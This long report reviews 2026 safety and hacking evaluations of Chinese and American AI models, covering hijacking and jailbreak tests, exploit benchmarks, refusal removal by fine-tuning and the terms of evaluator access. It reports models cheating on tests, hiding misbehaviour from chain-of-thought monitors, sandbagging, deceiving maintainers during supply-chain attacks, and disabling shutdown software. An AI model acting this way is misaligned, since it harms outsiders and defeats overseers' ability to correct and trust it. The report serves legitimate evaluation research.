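| Agent hijacking | Best of 31 public attacks | No attack succeeded |
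| Agent hijacking | Attacks tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed US models |
| Cyber refusals | 30 openly malicious requests | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Agentic exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks | Refused none |
| Biology | Sensitive questions | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models |

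The later argument about Kimi K3 depends on *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests how well models can write exploits, the programs or inputs that turn a software flaw into an attack. Lee and Brumley object that existing tests count a crash as a successful exploit, although the hard part comes after the crash. Their benchmark has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed version and the patch that fixed it, and can earn up to 16 "flags" per task for progress, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control. CAISI reports the percentage of all flags that a model captured, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% means that it captured an average of about 3.4 flags per task, not that it completed a fifth of the exploits.

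Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that all the flaws in ExploitBench already have patches. The test therefore measures how well a model exploits a flaw that someone else has found.

Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 scored close to the American models on several tests. It narrowly beat Opus 4.8 on three of the five mathematics and science sets and trailed it on the other two by five points at most.

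Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, citing PortBench, a private benchmark of its own whose tasks could not have been in the models' training data. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, less than six points behind GPT-5.5. One explanation for the wider gap on PortBench is that GLM-5.2 was trained on some of the public tasks. But Opus 4.8 also did worse relative to GPT-5.5 on PortBench, scoring 17 points lower after scoring higher on SWE-bench Verified, so the pattern isn't unique to Chinese models. The two benchmarks also test different work, as PortBench involves rewriting a program in another language.

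#### Hijacking

Z.ai's best result in the report came from the hijacking tests, in which no attack got GLM-5.2 to carry out the attacker's task. CAISI placed public attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent had to read. For each model, it found which attack worked best on a set of practice scenarios, then used that attack in the scored test, much as a competent attacker would.

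CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks against each model separately. GLM-5.2 did worse than the closed American models, but those models had their filters on. This test covered only one attacker task and one way of delivering it, so it is much weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

Eric Hartford had complained that CAISI blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models share. The Chinese models in the new test all ran without filters, so GLM-5.2's advantage over the others must come from the model itself, most likely from its training. An open-weight model can evidently resist at least the known attacks. This result supports Hartford's view that the weakness of DeepSeek's models isn't a weakness of Chinese models in general, but it undermines his argument that openness was to blame.

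#### Refusals

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. It measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained. The detail matters because a jailbroken model can appear to cooperate and still produce nothing useful. The best jailbreak for GLM-5.2 tended to reduce the detail in its answers.

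The model behaved quite differently when CAISI had it develop exploits as an agent, never refusing in ten tasks of up to 300 turns each. CAISI suggests that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious. That is plausible, but the exploit test also used long tasks with tools, whereas the refusal test used single questions. CAISI would have to vary the stated purpose and keep the task the same to separate the effects of these two differences.

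How far this counts as a fault is also debatable. Security staff write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. The developer of a closed model can respond by giving vetted customers more access than others, but Z.ai can't do this with weights that anyone can download.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon. The American models were tested with their filters on, including biology-specific ones where the developer had set them up. Those filters may explain part of the gap, but they can't explain why GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models.

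These results measure only how easily the model can be misused through prompting. CAISI calls them a lower bound because it didn't test copies of the model with the refusals removed.

### What Z.ai had not published

Throughout the report, CAISI presents its own findings alongside those of the developer, Z.ai. For cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards, it notes that Z.ai reported no results.

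Readers therefore had no developer's hacking score to compare with CAISI's. DeepSeek's figures for V4 had differed from CAISI's, which showed how much the results depended on the choice of tests. If GLM-5.2 worked poorly with CAISI's agent software, readers had no figure from Z.ai to help them notice. Outsiders could at least rerun ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are public.

Outsiders can't rerun the hijacking, refusal or biology tests, because CAISI created them and keeps them private. They have to trust CAISI about both the good result on hijacking and the poor one on biology.

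Readers also couldn't tell from the report whether Z.ai had tested for any of this before releasing weights it can't withdraw. The company may have decided that help with exploits was acceptable, or it may never have checked. Without published test results or a published standard from Z.ai, nobody could hold it to one.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives some independent support to CAISI's assessment of hacking ability. It also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, and found the same at all four levels of difficulty. On simulated networks, where the model has to keep a long attack going, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. It also notes that when a run stalls, it is unclear whether the model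 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two private testers, Graphistry and Semgrep, had rated GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, higher than CAISI did. Their results don't contradict CAISI's, because they tested security investigations and finding flaws, which are different skills from writing exploits. If the testers used the public versions of the American models, filters may also have lowered those models' scores.

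### Kimi K3 before the release of its weights

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July. They updated it on 12 August without stating what they had changed.

The timing was useful because it gave network defenders a few days' warning before the weights became public, after which nobody could take them back. Neither institute claimed any power to delay the release, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights. According to TechInformed, the licence lets anyone modify the model, with conditions on branding and on some businesses that host it for others.

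Testing early also made the assessment much narrower than the GLM-5.2 assessment. It covered only hacking, and the institutes say they ran only selected tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. Unless Moonshot gave them the weights in advance, they must have first used a copy on someone else's servers.

Whether the host ran filters affects how to read their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. If it did, those filters failed too, which would be a worse result for Moonshot than CAISI's finding was for Z.ai. If it didn't, the two findings are similar. The American models again had their system-level safeguards off, so the assessment can't show how the public versions would have responded to the same tasks.

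#### ExploitBench

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

Kimi K3's score and its count of complete exploits are both needed to judge its ability. Its score of 32% amounts to about five of the 16 flags per task, so it made real progress on the early stages but never completed the last one. If the test had counted only complete exploits, Kimi K3 would have scored zero and its lead over GLM-5.2 would have been hidden. Lee and Brumley complain that other tests count crashes as successes, which would have hidden much of the gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders.

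#### The simulated corporate network

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average with a budget of 100 million tokens, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must therefore have ended at about step 15 on average. Four publicly available closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate any model's success rate precisely, but the difference between one success and seven is large.

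TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. So a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the work, probably much less.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They caution that the simulation had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers had also built in a route that works, which a real network may not have.

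They also urge caution about their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability. They used the same kind of statistical model as CAISI had for DeepSeek V4, but Kimi K3's estimate is based only on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the other models' estimates are based on more tasks of more kinds. Kimi K3's estimate therefore has a wider margin of error, and it could be inaccurate if the model is unusually good or bad at exploiting browser flaws.

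*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, gives some reason to trust the ranking. Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable over long tasks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of the firm's sets. Kimi K3 made progress on a harder set but solved none of those challenges, which resembles its result on ExploitBench.

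### Two scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report, with a margin of 0.9 points. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published less than a week later, GLM-5.2's score is 24%. The institutes do not explain the change.

Differences in the test software could well account for it. CAISI got the 21.4% with its own re-implementation of ExploitBench. The blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview's score on the public leaderboard in May was 9.90 flags out of 16 (about 62%) with an optional setting called AutoNudge and 9.55 (about 60%) without it. In CAISI's version, with AutoNudge on, the same model scored 57.2%, nearly five points lower than on the leaderboard with that setting.

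Z.ai later published its own score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The joint figure is closer to that score than to CAISI's earlier one, possibly because the two institutes had switched to the benchmark's official software. They may equally have run more attempts or corrected an error, and neither document shows which explanation is correct.

The change affects the gap between the models but not their order. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points in the joint assessment. Using GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report instead would make the lead almost 11 points.

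### GLM-5.3 and other tests up to November 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and this time it published hacking results. It also warned that the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This partly filled the gap CAISI had noted a month earlier.

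Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* attributes the gain to training the same underlying model further on more tasks. CAISI's July scores therefore measured GLM-5.2 as released, not the most its base model could do after further training. The model's weights are open, so others can try training it further, and the only obstacle is that few have Z.ai's computing power or training tasks.

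UK AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it on ExploitBench within about four months. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic is a competitor that argues for controlled access to such models, so it has an interest in the result, but the result is consistent with Z.ai's own figures.

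Anthropic's numbers can't be combined with those from the Kimi K3 assessment. In that assessment, the leading models reached the most severe outcome on about half of the tasks, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of Anthropic's attempts. The institutes may have compared Kimi K3 with newer models or counted attempts differently.

Anthropic also made a copy of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals, which CAISI had not done. The copy could still do most of the model's normal tasks. A good refusal score is therefore little evidence of how well an open-weight model would resist misuse by a determined attacker with some technical skill. Tests of resistance to hijacking do not have this limitation, because the attacker is an outsider and the person running the model has every reason to keep its defences.

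GLM-5.3 looked weaker in longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported in October that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, though the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In separate tests it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, so a score that counts only correct answers could overstate its ability. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

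The Chinese models did much better in the newest comparison. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test that the Israeli company A Security published on 23 November. The test used web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, as did Google's closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other closed models found fewer.

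A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. But it chose five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI and none from Anthropic, and it ran all of them inside its own commercial attack system. The magazine doesn't report whether the closed models had their filters on. The result shows that open-weight models can be excellent at one kind of security work, but it is weak evidence that they have overtaken the leading American models.

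Estimates of the overall gap had grown by then. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap might be widening to nine months. On an index of general ability, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. A recent change in the index's method had slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing, so the wider gap is not entirely due to the models themselves.

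Moonshot has tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that someone who downloads the model can't simply switch off. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the company removed dangerous hacking data and still produced a model that scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark.

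## Tests of American models with the developer's cooperation

CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without asking Z.ai. The leading American models are closed, so a tester who wants more than a customer's access has to ask the developer, who can set conditions. In 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under such arrangements, and METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

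### The voluntary agreements

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. By the end of that year, according to UK AISI's blog, they had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes.

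UK AISI went on to announce a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards. Also in May 2026, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, so all these developers are American-owned. Neither Chinese developers nor France's Mistral appear in any of the announcements.

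OpenAI's most detailed example of work under the agreements is CAISI's July 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped its staff understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. When it combined them with agent hijacking, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. An outsider could also have attacked the released version, but without what CAISI had learned from early access. This account comes from OpenAI, which chose which examples to publish.

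### What the evaluators received

UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026, and METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. On 28 September, UK AISI described a new evaluation in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The table shows what these three reports disclose about the terms.

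| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and publisher | UK AISI | METR | UK AISI |
| Version | No checkpoint named | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | No checkpoint named |
| Filters | No details | No details | Hacking filters off |
| Raw chain of thought | No details | Yes | Yes |
| Time allowed | No details | No details | No details |
| Developer's review of the report | No details | OpenAI's approval required | No details |

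"Railfree" is OpenAI's name for a helpful-only version of a model. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, says that UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested Astra before its public release.

None of the three reports states how long the evaluator had. Where the review cells are empty, a review may still have taken place. Anthropic and OpenAI may well have read UK AISI's drafts, as developers usually do, but only METR discloses its review arrangement.

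### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test. One used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind of test was a simulated network attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institutes later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have scored higher with a higher limit.

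Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office systems it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

Only some of UK AISI's comparisons between Mythos Preview and older models are like for like. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten attempts at The Last Ones with the same token limit as Mythos Preview, but Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had a tenth of that limit. Stephenson Harwood credits UK AISI with being able to compare the models like for like because it has run the same tests since 2023, but UK AISI has also replaced its tests with harder ones as models improved.

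UK AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. In July the institutes used the same phrase for Kimi K3, which did clearly worse on the same network. Because the phrase was applied to both models, their step counts are a better basis for ranking them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

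METR measures a model's "time horizon", the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, measured how consistently it finished each one, and estimated its time horizon from the results.

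Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
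|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If evaluators count the cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than a day. If they exclude those four attempts, it solved three of six, and its horizon is exactly a day. If they count them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than a day. In that last case, if the suite has no tasks longer than a day, evaluators have to estimate the horizon by extending the curve past the data.

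Similarly, excluding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. This is why the upper end of that interval is as high as 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Rejecting such successes had roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, but for Sol the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model did the task as set, but it underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the task affect how often a model cheats, so the same model could get a different score under different instructions. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so the ranking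 Transformer bases on the 11.3-hour figure, which puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, is unreliable.

METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is probably sound, but it rests partly on the developer's own measurements because the independent measurement had failed.

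### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

UK AISI tested how often Astra would attack outsiders when it had permission to attack only a practice target. The test followed several real incidents in which AI agents had carried out supply-chain attacks or done similar things during tests. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses.

Souly and colleagues generated 100 scenarios with an automated pipeline and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. Astra usually started with a summary of a long hacking exercise in which every approach so far had failed. The instructions listed the parts of the network it could attack, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the whole environment by writing the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system.

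Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested in fewer scenarios. Astra created false identities and misled the project's simulated maintainers about what its contributions did. Many runs stalled at the false-identity stage, so the rates might have been higher with more turns.

The researchers then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it.

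Astra also asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs of these scenarios, which the two earlier models never did. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after writing in its chain of thought that the message was probably automated.

Souly and colleagues regard "simulation awareness" as the main weakness of the test. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. It seems to have done so more often than the earlier models, which may explain part of the difference between them. But its stated reasons weren't reliable. It once dismissed a string as fake for having 63 characters, when the string had the correct 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

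### OpenAI's account of the same tests

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 25 days before UK AISI published its report, and summarised the institute's findings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two accounts describe the same behaviour but give different figures.

| | System card, 3 September | UK AISI's report, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks under the standard instructions | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29% of runs |
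| Attacks with the scope made explicit | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | 4 of 49 runs (8%), in the ten chosen scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard instructions | No figure | 6% |
| GPT-5.5, standard instructions | No figure | 0% |

The figures in the second row aren't comparable, because UK AISI chose its ten scenarios for their high rates. The difference in the first row is harder to explain. Souly and colleagues write that the card's results came from an earlier version of the test with a less realistic simulation. If Astra had attacked only because it could tell its targets were fake, a more realistic simulation should have lowered the rate, but the rate more than doubled. This is some evidence against the most innocent explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the scenarios or the scoring may also have changed, and neither document shows that both figures come from the same version of Astra.

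OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result on the day of release, along with UK AISI's cautions about it. But the card does not compare that result with those of earlier models. OpenAI states in the card's opening summary that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", while UK AISI found that Astra attacked outsiders almost five times as often as Sol. UK AISI may not have had the figures for Sol by 3 September, but the card does compare the two models on other UK AISI tests, including some in which Astra did worse. OpenAI updated the card several times in September, and its change log lists no revision of the supply-chain results.

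Both claims could be true, because a model can behave better in everyday programming and worse in a hacking exercise where everything else has failed. OpenAI based its claim mainly on tests such as a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra got 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol got 73. However, OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by reading the models' chains of thought, and it reports in the same card that Astra's are less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra may therefore have got fewer flags partly because it wrote less down.

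### Who chooses the evaluator, the scope and the time

OpenAI decided which groups would test Astra, what each would receive and for how long. Apollo Research had three days, and for two of them it could use a version with a visible chain of thought at full speed. It had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5 instead. Apollo found low rates of misbehavior in Astra, which falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo believes the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

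UK AISI also ran short of time. It was testing whether Astra could evade the monitoring that OpenAI relies on, but didn't complete the tests of the model working as an agent, where monitoring matters most. OpenAI reports these limits in the card but released the model anyway, and none of the evaluators had the power to require more time.

A developer can also influence an evaluator without giving any instructions, because an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" and for the depth of evaluation it allowed. The thanks may be deserved, and Irregular's findings were not flattering to a company worried about misuse, but a reader can't tell how much the relationship affected the report.

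METR discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or soften anything. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

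METR's statement that OpenAI changed nothing is good evidence about this report. But a right to block matters when an evaluator's conclusion would delay a release or damage the company, and the statement isn't evidence of what happens in those cases.

UK AISI's record is more encouraging. It published the Astra results even though it depends on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI still gave it a pre-release version of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. But a company may find it harder to deny access to a government institute than to a small non-profit, and one example doesn't show how a less confident company would react.

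### What only the developer can provide

The best argument for accepting these terms is that the most useful tests are impossible without them. OpenAI's hacking filters would probably have blocked much of what Astra did in UK AISI's simulations, so a tester with an ordinary account would have learned little about the model itself. Without the raw chain of thought, nobody could have found that Astra sometimes went ahead after recognising a reply as automated. METR received reports of incidents inside OpenAI that no outsider could have found by sending prompts, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

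The disadvantage of testing with the filters off is that the results don't describe the product people use. This became a public dispute on 1 December 2026, when UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had written in April that its undefended networks would soon be too easy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the new network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's head said it had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer.

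TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released one has stricter safeguards, with further checks for customers who want broader access. That is a fair point about what an ordinary customer can do with the model today, but it doesn't address what the model could do if someone stole the weights or got past the filters, or if the model misbehaved inside OpenAI, where the public product's safeguards aren't the relevant ones.

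UK AISI listed several other reasons for caution. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and some standard Windows defences were off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models an easier starting position than the designers had intended.

Tests with the filters off can also go wrong. In July, the AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. OpenAI explains that the institute had turned off the filters and allowed live internet access, without telling the agents exactly how they could use it. Sol took two of these unsanctioned actions. The institute has since tightened its security, and it ran the later tests of Astra entirely in simulation. This is safer, but the simulated internet allowed Astra to suspect that its targets were fake.

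### Embedded evaluators

In June, METR had found Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had passed on the reports. A company that notices open cheating would probably also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra got about half as many serious flags as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was much better at evading monitors, mostly when told to. OpenAI instructed both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. These results do not prove that Astra hides misbehaviour in normal use, but they do mean that a low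 count of flags could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment.

METR thinks the usual pre-release test cannot settle this kind of question, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could have that access. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to host them. UK AISI's December results still came from the older arrangement, in which the developer supplies a pre-release model and the institute tests it on its own network.

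How much the pledges improve on this depends on who picks the evaluators, which records they can see and whether they can publish without permission. Under METR's contract, OpenAI could have blocked only conclusions that depended on private information. Nearly all of an embedded evaluator's findings would depend on such information, so the same contract would let the developer block nearly all of them.

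## Outside researchers who test without the developer's help

METR had to let OpenAI approve its report on Sol as a condition of access. Researchers who ask the developer for nothing can publish whatever they find, but they have only the access that any customer or downloader gets. Four groups published such tests in 2026. A mostly academic team tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Fangcun AI, a Beijing company, tested a DeepSeek model. Researchers based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai ranked six models from five developers. Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, measured how often Chinese models recognise that they are being tested.

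### Kimi K2.5 and its American rivals

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* compared Kimi with DeepSeek V3.2 and two closed American models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers came from Constellation (an AI safety research centre), the Anthropic Fellows Program and eight universities, including Oxford and Brown. Clark (2026) summarised the findings in *Import AI 454*.

| Area | Kimi K2.5's result |
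|---|---|
| Requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Far fewer refusals than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, at similar capability |
| Hacking | Behind the American models, well ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Automated audit of behaviour | Much more misaligned behaviour, flattery and cooperation with misuse than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics | More refusals than the American models, fewer than DeepSeek V3.2 |

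The first row combines a capability result with a safeguard result, and outsiders can measure safeguards much better than capability. An attacker using the public product would face the same refusals as any other customer, so a customer's account is the right place to count them. Capability is harder to measure because the team had no versions of GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 that answer everything. If those models refused any requests, their scores would be too low, and "similar" would overstate Kimi's capability relative to theirs.

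Clark saw no matching questions on sensitive Western topics in the political test, the same gap Hartford had noticed in CAISI's. He is less careful about alignment, where he sees "a very real east-west divide". Both American models in the study were closed and both Chinese ones were open, so openness could explain the divide equally well. He also suggests that less capable models tend to be less safe, since Kimi's problems were milder than DeepSeek's. In CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, however, V3.1 was more capable than R1-0528 but easier to hijack.

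The most useful experiment in the study required access to Kimi's weights. An expert red-teamer trained the model further to remove its refusals, which took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing. The refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 5%. The altered model gave detailed instructions for building bombs and making chemical weapons, and it seems to have kept nearly all of its abilities.

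Kimi refused 100% of HarmBench requests before the extra training, so a tester who used only HarmBench would have given it a perfect score, even though it refused far fewer weapons-related requests than its American rivals. A well-known public test set can become too easy to reveal differences between models, and developers can train on it.

The 5% figure shows how little Kimi's refusals would hinder someone with the right skills, though the $500 doesn't include the cost of acquiring those skills.

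### Shutdown tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. The evaluations tested whether the model acts beyond the user's instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

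In the tests that drew the most attention, the model received a warning that it was about to be shut down. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of these tests. The rate dropped to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

The 39% figure shows how often the model resisted shutdown when nobody had told it how to react, which is the usual situation because few operators think to write such an instruction. Much of this resistance may come from the model treating the shutdown as another obstacle to finishing its task. UK AISI found something similar with GPT-6 Astra, whose attacks on outsiders fell steeply after one sentence made the limits explicit. The 2% figure represents a worse kind of failure, because the model disobeyed a clear order. If the test resembled real use, an operator who gave that order to 1,000 agents could expect about 20 of them to resist.

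In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

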